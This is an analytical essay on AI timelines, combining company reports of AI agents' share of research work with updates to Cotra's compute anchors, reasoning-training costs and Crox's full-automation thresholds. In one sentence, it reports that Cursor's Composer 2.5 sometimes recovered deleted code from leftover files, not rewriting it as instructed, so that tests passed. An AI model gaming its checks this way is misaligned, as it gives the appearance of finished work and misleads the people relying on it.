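Company records have the advantage of covering real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding uncertain outcomes. Success rates had generally risen since January, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

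A second report under the same title, published in November with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, estimated the share of tasks that agents completed without intervention. OpenAI estimated that this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The type of task mattered more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

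These numbers are much lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. If β is between 0.6 and 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete between 83% and 93% of tasks about three hours long. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with each band represented by its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about two hours. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes. So the horizon on OpenAI's real work was perhaps a twentieth as long as on METR's tasks. It doubled in about five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. Some of the difference in length comes from OpenAI's stricter rule against interventions, and researchers may not always have used the strongest model.

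According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. If they now assign harder tasks, the agents have improved more than the figures show. But researchers also learn which tasks agents are good at, so the success rate on the tasks they assign is higher than it would be on a random sample of research work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26% of all the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models and may be too generous, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. Even so, this is the published figure closest to what forecasters need, because it is a share of all the work, including work that nobody gave to an AI.

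The amount of code AI writes is a less useful measure of how much research it can do. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, according to VibeCodeHQ. Neither number measures how much of the code was worth writing or how much time people spent deciding what it should do.

### From measurements to a share

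The success rate of AI agents, the share of work AI leads and the resulting speed-up can differ greatly for the same team. Suppose a team has 100 hours of research tasks a week and gives agents 50 hours' worth. The agents complete 23 hours' worth, a success rate of 46%, and people spend eight hours checking the results. Agents have then done 23% of the work, and people need 85 hours instead of 100, a speed-up of about 1.18x. If people planned every task in detail before handing it over, AI may have led none of the work.

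A speed-up also gives a rough upper limit on the share of work AI has taken over. If AI does a share s of the work without using any human time and leaves the rest unchanged, people finish all the work 1/(1 − s) times as fast. A speed-up of 1.55x would then mean that AI has taken over 35% of the work. The true share could be much lower, since AI might make every task somewhat faster without being able to do any of them alone.

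| Measurement | Result | Share of research or coding work it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's later developer study | 1.04x–1.2x | up to 4–17% |
| OpenAI researchers' trade-off between agents and compute | about 1.3x | up to 25% |
| Work led by Claude at Anthropic | 26% | about 26%, or less after allowing for supervision |
| Redwood Research's guess for Anthropic | 1.55x | up to 35% |
| Tasks OpenAI's agents completed unaided | 35–46% | up to 35–46%, if the tasks were typical |
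| Anthropic's staff survey | 4x | up to 75% |

The ceilings apply to what AI was doing at the time. Davidson's "readily" also covers tasks that companies could soon hand over but haven't yet, so the readily automatable share may be higher. It may also be lower because of supervision and unreliability, since AI can't readily perform a task if a researcher has to step in when it fails.

A range of about 15–40% of AI research tasks seems reasonable for late 2026. The developer study's estimate is probably too low, because of its selection effect and because AI companies use newer models. The 75% from the staff survey is hard to reconcile with Claude leading only 26% of the work several months later, although Claude also contributes to work that people lead. Weighting tasks by their value, as Davidson does, would justify a number near the bottom of the range, because the decisions that take researchers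 the fewest hours can matter most.

Even 40% would leave AI research dependent on people. Cotra thought in January that progress would "basically grind to a halt" if a company fired its technical staff and left everything to AI. Models have improved a lot since then. But in August, high-level planning was only a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and people were still deciding which results to pursue.

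## What follows from passing the lifetime anchor?

The lifetime anchor starts from 1e24 FLOP, which is about 1e15 FLOP per second over 1e9 seconds (32 years). GPT-4's training run used about 2e25 FLOP, 20 times as much, and Grok 4's used 5e26, 500 times as much, before accounting for better algorithms. Neither model transformed the economy, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods developers have used.

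Cotra never expected it to be enough. She raised the anchor to 1e27 FLOP, and to 1e28 after discounting amounts that developers had already tried. Whether developers have passed this adjusted version depends on how one counts. Her unit is FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so Grok 4's total has to be multiplied by five years of algorithmic progress:

| Assumed algorithmic progress since 2020 | Grok 4 in 2020-FLOP | Past 1e27? | Past 1e28? |
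| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (physical compute) | 5e26 | no | no |
| Doubling every 2–3 years | 1.6e27–2.8e27 | yes | no |
| 2x a year | 1.6e28 | yes | yes |
| 3x a year | 1.2e29 | yes | yes |

The second row uses Cotra's assumed rate, as Epoch AI summarises it. More recent measurements fit the last two rows better, so developers have probably passed the adjusted anchor too. They may also be close to GPT-N, the anchor of about 3e29 that Cotra added in 2022. At 3x a year, Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5.0 comes to about 2.2e29.

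Passing the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor doesn't refute it, because half of the distribution's probability lies above that median of 1e28 FLOP, and its upper tail is long. But developers have tried something close to the method she thought most likely to reach transformative AI with the compute this anchor predicts. That method was to train a fairly small model, running at 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, with feedback within one to ten seconds. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and three tokens per subjective second, already ran at about 1e12 FLOP per subjective second. She also considered a large model that learns about as efficiently as a child, but nobody has built one.

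### Two updates in opposite directions

Transformative AI has not yet arrived, which rules out low compute requirements and raises the median of the remaining distribution. But the impressive abilities of existing models lower the median by making requirements not far above current compute more likely.

Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster put the median requirement at 1e32 2020-FLOP, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude and a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale. Developers have since reached about 1e29, one standard deviation below the median, without producing transformative AI. That rules out 16% of the distribution. The new median, which splits the remaining 84% in half, is about 4e32.

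Suppose the abilities of today's models were three times as likely to appear by 1e29 if the requirement is below 1e33 as if it is above. The range below 1e33 holds 56% of the remaining probability. Tripling the weight of that range and rescaling the total to 100% raises its share to 79% and lowers the median to about 5e31.

The result depends on the ratio:

| How much likelier the abilities are if the requirement is below 1e33 | Median requirement | Chance that it is between 1e29 and 1e31 |
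| --- | --- | --- |
| Original distribution, no update | 1e32 | 21% |
| 1x (abilities tell us nothing) | 4e32 | 25% |
| 1.75x | 1e32 | 31% |
| 2x | 8e31 | 32% |
| 3x | 5e31 | 35% |
| 10x | 2e31 | 41% |

The two updates cancel at a ratio of 1.75. Above that ratio the median falls, but always by less than an order of magnitude, because this evidence is equally likely under any requirement below 1e33. The probability that the requirement is within a factor of 100 of today's largest runs rises in every row, even where the median goes up.

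A ratio of two or three for all the evidence together seems reasonable to me as a starting point for the example, but it is a judgement. Cotra expected models with short horizons to do routine programming and research chores even if transformative AI needed far more compute, so those abilities aren't much evidence for a low requirement. A requirement of 1e36 is harder to reconcile with models that lead a quarter of a company's research.

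 The ratios for time horizons, benchmarks and coding can't simply be multiplied together either, because the same underlying progress produced all three.

The dividing line matters as much as the ratio. With a ratio of three, setting the line at 1e31 instead of 1e33 lowers the median to about 1e31, while setting it at 1e35 puts the median at 1.6e32, higher than where it started. A forecaster who thinks today's abilities are surprising only if the requirement is above 1e35 should therefore raise their estimate slightly.

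The example is also too strict in ruling out every requirement below 1e29. A requirement in Cotra's sense allows researchers two to five years to experiment with the compute, and developers only reached Grok 4's level in 2025. They have had GPT-4's level, about 5e26 2020-FLOP, for more than three years, but only 4% of the distribution lies below that. If the absence of transformative AI removes half of the probability below 1e29, the first update raises the median to 2e32 instead of 4e32.

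Above 1e29, however, the absence of transformative AI is hardly evidence. In 2020 Cotra's discount for low requirements extended to 10,000 times the compute of the largest training run, because that run, AlphaStar's, had cost only about $1 million. Grok 4's run cost about $490 million, and 10,000 times that is almost $5 trillion. No company could spend that much, so we can infer little from the absence of such a run.

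A wider starting distribution also changes the result. Matthew Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, pointed out that Cotra's mixture gives non-negligible probability to anything from 1e24 to 1e50 FLOP. If the standard deviation in the example is five orders of magnitude instead of three, ruling out everything below 1e29 raises the median to 6e33, and a ratio of three brings it back to 9e31, almost exactly where it started.

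Barnett's main complaint was that Cotra used single numbers for the growth of compute and algorithms, which made her dates look more certain than they should have. Uncertainty about algorithms affects this calculation too. If algorithms improved 10x a year, Grok 4 used about 5e31 2020-FLOP, and its failure to transform the economy rules out 46% of the original distribution. The median requirement rises to 7e33 2020-FLOP, but developers would be closer to reaching it, because 7e33 is 140 times Grok 4's total, while the main example's median of 4e32 is 4,000 times its Grok 4 total of 1e29.

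### Why wasn't 1e24 enough?

One explanation is that current training methods learn less per operation than a brain does. In that case developers can make up the difference with more compute, and only the amount is uncertain. Grok 4 suggests they would need more than 500 times the lifetime anchor.

That number is uncertain, though. If the brain performs 1e17 FLOP per second rather than 1e15, a lifetime comes to 1e26 FLOP, which is more than GPT-4's training compute and a fifth of Grok 4's. People may also be born with knowledge that came from evolution, and the lifetime figure doesn't count the compute that produced it.

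Models have also used computation differently from brains. GPT-3's training took about a third of the computation a brain does in a lifetime but covered 100 lifetimes of reading, because it used only about 1/300 as much computation as a brain would for each second of reading. Nobody has trained a brain-sized network on a single lifetime of experience, so the results so far don't show what such a network would learn.

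The other explanation is that nobody has found the right algorithm. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, explores a scenario in which human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and that people could understand but haven't yet worked out. He doesn't fully endorse these assumptions. If they are right, they would explain why companies haven't trained a transformative model with 1e24 FLOP. In this scenario, he thinks the probability is above about 25% that training would cost less than $10 million once researchers understood the algorithm.

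Byrnes also rejects Cotra's thousandfold adjustment, which she based partly on how much worse human products are than natural ones. He considers this double counting. By his rough estimate, chips performing 1e15 FLOP per second would draw about 200 kilowatts, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. The estimate in FLOP therefore already includes a 10,000-fold disadvantage in energy, and Cotra's factor would add another thousandfold.

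He would even expect a brain-like algorithm to need less computation than the brain estimate implies. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer to do so by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Similarly, one line of code that computes a sine wave might replace a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm.

The double-counting argument is a good reply to the comparison with manufactured goods, but not to Cotra's evidence about data. A model that needs 100 lifetimes of text uses many extra operations, however efficient the chips are. Byrnes avoids this problem only by assuming an algorithm that learns from as little data as a brain does.

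The two explanations call for different updates. If current methods are inefficient, every larger run that falls short rules out a few more possible values for the compute requirement. If an algorithm is missing, we can't learn from runs with existing methods how much compute it would need. The chance of finding that algorithm depends on researchers and their experiments. At 2% a year, for example, it would be 18% over ten years. A discovery could then cut the requirement from 1e32 to 1e24 FLOP at once, and a company that can afford to train Grok 4 could afford 500 runs of that size.

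In Cotra's framework, this would count as a sudden jump in algorithmic efficiency, since researchers in 2020 didn't have the algorithm. Someone who finds Byrnes's scenario plausible should therefore add a yearly chance of a discovery to their forecast rather than put more weight on the lifetime anchor. They should also allow for a delay while people build mature tools for the new method. Byrnes guesses this would take three to six years, since deep learning took seven years to get from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019. Coding agents could probably shorten that delay now.

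There is little sign of such a discovery so far. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, counts only two sharp accelerations in AI progress, one in the growth of training runs around 2010 and one in the growth of time horizons around 2024, when models started using more computation on each answer. Neither came from a brain-like algorithm. Deep learning's success at research and programming also makes it less likely that transformative AI requires one.

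### Reweighting the six anchors

The table below applies the same two updates to Cotra's full mixture. It treats each anchor as a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, centred on her median for that anchor, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Her own distributions have more complicated shapes, but this mixture reproduces her overall median of about 1e35. The third column excludes everything below 1e29 2020-FLOP, and the fourth also triples the weight of everything between 1e29 and 1e33.

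| Anchor | Cotra's weight | After ruling out requirements below 1e29 | After also counting abilities, at 3x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Short-horizon network | 20% | 17% | 25% |
| Genome | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Medium-horizon network | 30% | 32% | 33% |
| Long-horizon network | 15% | 17% | 12% |
| Evolution | 10% | 11% | 7% |
| More than evolution | 10% | 11% | 7% |
| **Median requirement** | **1e35** | **5e35** | **7e32** |

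The lifetime anchor loses weight overall, even though the abilities favour low compute requirements, because 63% of its probability was below 1e29. This slightly overstates the loss, because Cotra had already discounted the lowest amounts. The short-horizon network gains the most weight, and the medium-horizon network remains the most likely.

The median falls by more than two orders of magnitude, mostly because the estimates within the anchors fall. The weights on the anchors change less. The medium-horizon network, for instance, keeps about a third of the weight, but its median drops from 3e34 to 6e32.

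The size of the fall depends partly on the arbitrary choice of 1e33 as the dividing line. Tripling the weight of requirements below 1e33 is just enough to put half of the total weight there. Doubling it gives a median of about 1.3e34, and multiplying it by 1.4 leaves the median at 1e35. These numbers support lowering Cotra's median if today's abilities are even modestly more likely under low requirements, but they don't support any particular new value.

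### Would one anchor have been enough?

Alexander claims that the choice of anchors hardly matters because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. He argues that keeping only the most plausible one, the medium-horizon network, would therefore barely change the forecast.

He is right about the median. The medium-horizon anchor alone gives 3e34 FLOP, and the mixture gives 1e35. At the 10.7x annual growth in effective compute that he cites, developers would cover that difference in about six months. After both updates, the two are even closer, at 6e32 and 7e32.

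The claim fails for the tails. In the simplified mixture, the requirement has a 20% chance of being below 1e31 and a 30% chance of being above 1e38. With the medium-horizon anchor alone, each chance is 12%. The choice between them noticeably changes the estimated probability of transformative AI in the next few years.

The estimated compute requirement also depends on which anchor is considered most plausible. The short-horizon network alone would give 1e31 FLOP and the long-horizon network 1e38. Alexander leans towards something between the medium and long horizons. He cites a guess by the AI Futures Project that AI needs a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development, and concludes that all three of Cotra's horizons may be off by at least a factor of ten. Time horizons and effective horizon lengths measure different things, but an effective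 horizon of a month would be about 80 times longer than the medium anchor's 8.8 hours, which would raise the requirement from 3e34 to about 2.5e36 FLOP.

Alexander also argues that differences between horizons look small compared with the growth of effective compute. The short- and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. Developers would need almost 13 years to cover that distance at the 3.6x annual growth that he says Cotra and Davidson expected, but less than seven at 10.7x. Faster growth makes the choice of anchor less important for dates, but it doesn't narrow the range of compute that transformative AI might require.

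## What did reasoning and agent training reveal about the cost of long tasks?

Cotra's short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors differ mainly in the effective horizon length, which is the amount of experience a model needs to learn whether it did well. Training compute grows in proportion to this length. If a model could learn day-long work only from day-long attempts, and needed as many attempts as it needs data points to learn to predict text, its training would take about 86,000 times as much compute as training with feedback every second. Nobody could check this in 2020, but since late 2024 developers have trained models on long attempts, and some have disclosed roughly how much compute it took.

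### How developers train a model to do long tasks

Pretraining gives the model feedback on every token it predicts. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes out its reasoning as it attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. The finished model can then use more computation on a hard question by reasoning for longer, which is called inference scaling.

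Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes how this works for a coding agent. Cursor, which makes programming tools, started from an open model, Kimi K2.5, and trained it further on code before the reinforcement learning. In one kind of practice task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program that has many tests. The model then has to rebuild the feature, and it succeeds if the tests pass.

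Attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. At three tokens per subjective second, 300,000 tokens equal about 28 subjective hours, well inside Cotra's medium band. A single score at the end gives little indication of which of several hundred steps went wrong, so Cursor also corrects the model partway through. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a list of the available tools at that point, records the model's changed next-token probabilities, and trains the model to produce them without the list. In 2020, Cotra listed early feedback of this kind as one way to avoid long horizons.

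Better pretraining also leaves less to learn from long attempts. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that models with lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning.

### What the long attempts cost

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) collects early figures on the compute used for reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that scored about as well as OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, took roughly 6e23 FLOP of reinforcement learning, or 20% of its pretraining compute. The share was under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both of those models were first trained on reasoning generated by other models, so their figures probably understate the compute needed to advance the frontier. OpenAI used ten times as much compute on o3 as on o1, almost certainly meaning reinforcement learning compute,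 but never disclosed how much it used on o1.

The share has grown a lot since then, at least at one company. Cursor used 85% of Composer 2.5's compute for additional training and reinforcement learning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not made comparable figures for 2026 public.

These shares give a rough estimate of the effective horizon. Pretraining on text has a horizon of about one subjective second. If long attempts take R times as much compute as pretraining, they multiply the total by 1 + R. In Cotra's formula, raising the horizon of all the data from one second to 1 + R seconds has the same effect, so:

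H ≈ 1 + R

| Model | Long attempts relative to pretraining (R) | Implied effective horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | under 0.01 | 1 second |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | about 0.2 | 1.2 seconds |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | at most 5.7 | at most 6.7 seconds |
| Median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor | about 32,000 | 8.8 hours |

The value for Composer 2.5 is an upper bound because the 85% includes ordinary further training on code. Cotra's example of a mixed training set gives a similar number, about nine seconds, if 90% of the data goes to one-second skills, 90% of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on.

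The horizon stays short because models need few long attempts. DeepSeek-R1 generated about two trillion tokens during reinforcement learning. If each attempt ran to 10,000 tokens, the length Epoch AI assumed for Phi-4-reasoning, the model made 200 million attempts, each lasting nearly an hour of subjective time. Under Cotra's formula, a model of GPT-3's size would need 1.7 trillion data points, more than 8,000 times as many.

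A likely reason is that people have already done the long tasks and published the results. A model that learns to predict code, proofs and explanations picks up much of the skill from feedback on single tokens, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to apply that skill over many steps. If so, the saving in compute would be smaller for work that people rarely write down.

The table shows how much compute developers used to train models that have not transformed the economy, so we can't infer from it how much a transformative model would need. But it shows that the naive default was wrong for checkable work. Even if 90% of the compute behind a 2026 Claude model went into reinforcement learning, R would be 9 and the effective horizon would be ten seconds.

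### Task length is a different quantity

METR time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete, rose about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treats these results as a test of Cotra's anchors. He argues that the "seconds" anchor is ruled out because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds.

The "seconds" in Cotra's short-horizon anchor refer to the length of the feedback loop during training, and the trained model could work on tasks of any length. Models that were trained with an effective horizon of seconds and can work for hours are, if anything, evidence for the anchor. Nobody has tested it, because the largest known training runs used roughly 100 times less compute than its median of 1e31 FLOP.

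The confusion is understandable, because Cotra's default case linked the length of training episodes to the time a person takes to learn a skill. Alexander is also right that AI able to do only tasks that take seconds would not be transformative, and he has a good argument that transformative AI won't need to handle tasks that take years. He suggests that many employees of AI companies may stay for less than a year, and that a succession of such people can still finish valuable projects.

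Comparing growth in total compute with growth in time horizons doesn't settle whether Cotra's formula is right. If Opus 4.6 is among the majority of 2026 Claude models that took less than 1e26 FLOP, physical compute rose less than fivefold while the time horizon rose 200-fold. But after including three years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, effective compute rose as much as 135-fold, which is close to what we would expect if compute had to grow in proportion to task length. The split of compute between pretraining and long attempts is much better evidence, because it directly measures how much compute long feedback takes.

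Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same saving twice. Training a model mostly on short feedback, then on relatively few long attempts, is a large part of the algorithmic progress since 2022. A forecaster can lower the estimate of how much compute older algorithms require, because researchers in 2020 would have found this method within a few years if they had had the compute. Or the forecaster can leave the requirement unchanged and count the method as later progress toward it. A forecaster who lowers the requirement for this reason should leave the gain out of the conversion to effective compute.

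### Better training or longer thinking?

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated how much extra pretraining would have given the same improvement as reasoning. For OpenAI's models, it fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the curve implied that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1. Across three benchmarks and two companies' models, the central estimate was tenfold, with a range from no gain to 100-fold. But the reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute.

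The tenfold figure comes from science and mathematics questions with definite answers. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and its examples of small gains include creative writing and guessing where a photo was taken. The estimate is also unreliable for long agentic tasks. Older models can't complete some of them however long they run, so a curve based on weaker models' scores can't provide a meaningful multiple.

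Part of the gain comes from computation that users pay for each time they ask a question. Epoch AI put this at about half, by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both with and without its extended thinking. Toby Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, noticed that the newer model wrote about twice as much even with its thinking switched off. He therefore compared the two models at equal answer lengths:

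| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

If points converted evenly into orders of magnitude of compute, training alone would account for only 1.2x to 2.4x of the tenfold gain. This conversion is crude because scores can't rise above 100%. Training also contributed to the rest of the gain, since it taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long.

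Ord also argued that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, developers would need 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more for inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better algorithms have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since. In one small-scale comparison, a newer method raised scores more than twice as much as an older one for each tenfold increase in compute.

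The same reply argues that long reasoning does not stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score. Each token was more expensive, but the total cost was still only about a third as much. Epoch AI thinks the cost of a fixed capability falls very roughly 5–10x a year.

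A longer task uses more computation, just as it takes a person more hours. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from spending more relative to what a person would cost. By this standard, inference scaling mattered much less than Ord's benchmarks suggest. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that Redwood found the cost of AI completing METR tasks successfully stayed at around 3% of the human cost as the tasks got longer. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had argued in January that inference scaling might account for more than half of the gains in 2025. He withdrew much of that claim in July, though he noted that Redwood's work covers just one benchmark.

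The two results are compatible. Ord held the questions fixed and found that scores rose mostly because models reasoned for longer. Redwood let the tasks grow and found that AI was not becoming less affordable. Both results suggest that developers reached longer tasks without a matching increase in the size of training runs, partly because more of the computation now happens when people use the models.

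### Was the gain partly one-off?

Expanding reinforcement learning added little to total training compute while it was a small part of training. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can increase it 100-fold and only double the total. If it uses 20% as much, a tenfold increase makes the total 2.5 times larger, and once the two stages are equal, a tenfold increase makes it 5.5 times larger. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that growth like the jump from o1 to o3 could slow within about a year, because reinforcement learning would then grow only as fast as overall training compute, about 4x a year. Developers might also run short of suitable problems.

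*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, applies the argument to long tasks. Time horizons grew about 3x a year before 2024 and about 10x a year after that. The author expected growth to return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. Even then, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would leave time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, for little extra compute.

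The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. This is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, because developers began improving pretraining again in 2026, and those gains may have replaced fading ones from reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of its gains came only from training done after pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining loss then began falling much faster in February 2026, and Wiblin attributes the jump in ability with Claude Mythos mostly to a much larger new base model. Progress on Anthropic's own capability index seemed to return to its earlier rate after that jump, though this is based on only one further data point.

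METR's stricter measure, the 80% time horizon, had shown signs of a possible slowdown earlier. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that 80% horizons rose quickly until o3 and then seemed to return to their old slope from a higher level. Opus 4.6 was close to that line, even though its 50% time horizon looked like a leap. METR later changed its tasks, which makes it hard to follow this pattern through the rest of the year.

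The one-off argument changes the compute requirement less than one might expect. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 40 hours and 400 times GPT-4's effective compute, about the ratio for Claude Fable 5.0 at 3x a year. Time horizons would then have doubled 3.6 times for each tenfold increase in effective compute. A forecaster who thinks full automation of coding needs a time horizon of 1,000 hours, or about six months of work, would extrapolate to roughly 20 times more effective compute. If a tenfold part of the past increase in time horizons was one-off, the rate drops to 2.3 doublings, and the forecaster needs about 95 times more. This fivefold correction is small compared with the thousandfold or greater differences between Cotra's horizons.

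### Learning over weeks, and work that is hard to check

The evidence so far concerns tasks that a model can do with skills it already has, but Cotra's case for long horizons was about learning an unfamiliar skill as efficiently as a person does. METR's tasks barely test this kind of learning, because METR compares AI with people who are new to the project. Wiblin suggests that someone who knew the code well might finish some of the tasks in a tenth of the time. An employee gains that familiarity over weeks or months on the job.

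That kind of learning, known as continual learning, has shown little visible progress. Wiblin had seen essentially none by the time coding agents became useful in late 2025, and he thinks more data and compute best explain the agents' success. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project dismisses most proposed limits of current methods, but finds two especially plausible: continual learning and data efficiency. He thinks both have improved somewhat, though possibly by only a small fraction of the distance to human level.

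Cotra suggested in 2022 that it would be evidence of efficient learning if a model trained on several video games could learn to play a new one reasonably well within a few hours. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a similar benchmark, EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to measure whether AI improves with experience. Its results from July suggest that models struggle.

The other gap is work without quick, reliable checks. In Stockholm, Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a café, where the effects of a decision may take weeks to appear. The agent got the café running, but the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Many cafés run by people fail too, so one loss-making business is weak evidence. More broadly, Wiblin says that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on uncheckable ones. Even good tests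 can reward the wrong thing. Cursor found that Composer 2.5 had sometimes recovered deleted code from leftover files instead of rewriting it as instructed.

If these skills need long training episodes, the compute required depends on how many. DeepSeek-R1's training included roughly one hour-long attempt for every 17,000 one-second data points. A month is about 2.6 million subjective seconds, so month-long episodes in the same proportion would give an effective horizon of about 150 seconds, still within Cotra's short band. One month-long episode for every hundred data points would give a horizon of about seven hours, near the middle of her medium band, and training would take around 170 times more compute. No public experiment shows which ratio is closer to what these skills would need, though a skill that people seldom write about would presumably need more episodes than programming does.

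Cotra's 2022 view was that coding models could transform AI research before any model learned efficiently, and it has held up well so far in one respect. Models now do a substantial part of AI research, and they learned to do it much as she described, through quick feedback, abundant code and checkable tasks. The large acceleration she expected to follow has not yet happened, and models still seem weak at choosing research projects, where feedback is slow. The evidence therefore supports a short effective horizon more strongly for automating coding than for automating all of AI research, and the long-horizon anchor remains largely untested for the full range of cognitive tasks.

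## How far does partial automation lower the full-automation threshold?

A forecaster can estimate the compute needed for full automation by starting with the share of tasks that existing models can do and using Davidson's curve to add the remaining gap. A 2025 update of Davidson's model, which Astral Codex Ten credits to John Crox, used this method and put the requirement at about 2e32 2022-FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's 1e36. The whole reduction depends on a guess about how much AI research the models of 2024 could do.

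### From 2.5% of tasks to 2e32 FLOP

Crox put the best models of late 2024 at about 1e27 2022-FLOP. Meta had published the size of Llama 3.1 405B and the amount of training data, from which Crox calculated its physical compute as about 3e25 FLOP. Adjusting for algorithmic progress at 3x a year gave about 5e26 2022-FLOP. OpenAI had published neither figure for o1, so Crox guessed its size from its price, which gave about 1e27.

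The share of AI research tasks that companies could automate with these models was harder to estimate. Crox thought it was between 1% and 10%, and chose 2.5% as a central value. Crox drew on two pieces of evidence, neither of which measures a share of tasks. On METR's RE-Bench, the models had done about as well as human experts who had four hours, at roughly a tenth of the cost, though people improved more when given more time. Crox also checked the low end against salaries. If AI could do 1% of a researcher's work, the researcher might pay about $500 a month for it, or 1.2% of a $500,000 annual salary. Crox found that plausible and probably too low.

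Davidson's central curve has six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% of tasks, two of them below 20%. If each doubling of the share below 20% takes the same increase in compute, going from 1% to 2.5% uses up 0.6 of the six orders of magnitude and leaves 5.4:

1e27 × 10^5.4 ≈ 2.5e32

Crox gives this as about 2e32. Other shares lead to these thresholds:

| Share of AI research tasks in late 2024 | Remaining gap (orders of magnitude) | Threshold for full automation (2022-FLOP) |
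| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6.0 | 1e33 |
| 2.5% | 5.4 | 2e32 |
| 5% | 4.9 | 8e31 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 3e31 |

So a tenfold disagreement about the share changes the threshold only about 30-fold. The assumed gap matters more. Crox's three scenarios change both, along with the growth of compute and algorithms:

| Scenario | Share in late 2024 | Gap from 1% to 100% (orders of magnitude) | Threshold (2022-FLOP) | Full automation |
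| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | about 2e30 | end of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | 2e32 | 2027–2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | 1e35 | 2035–2036 |

The aggressive threshold assumes that both parts of the gap shrink in proportion. The conservative scenario combines the lowest share with a wide gap, and its threshold is only ten times lower than Davidson's 1e36.

### Growth or the requirement?

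Crox also replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's, so that effective compute grows about 12x a year instead of 2.5x. Crox ran the model with each change separately and with both:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of cognitive tasks |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower threshold only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of 2030 is an average over the three scenarios.

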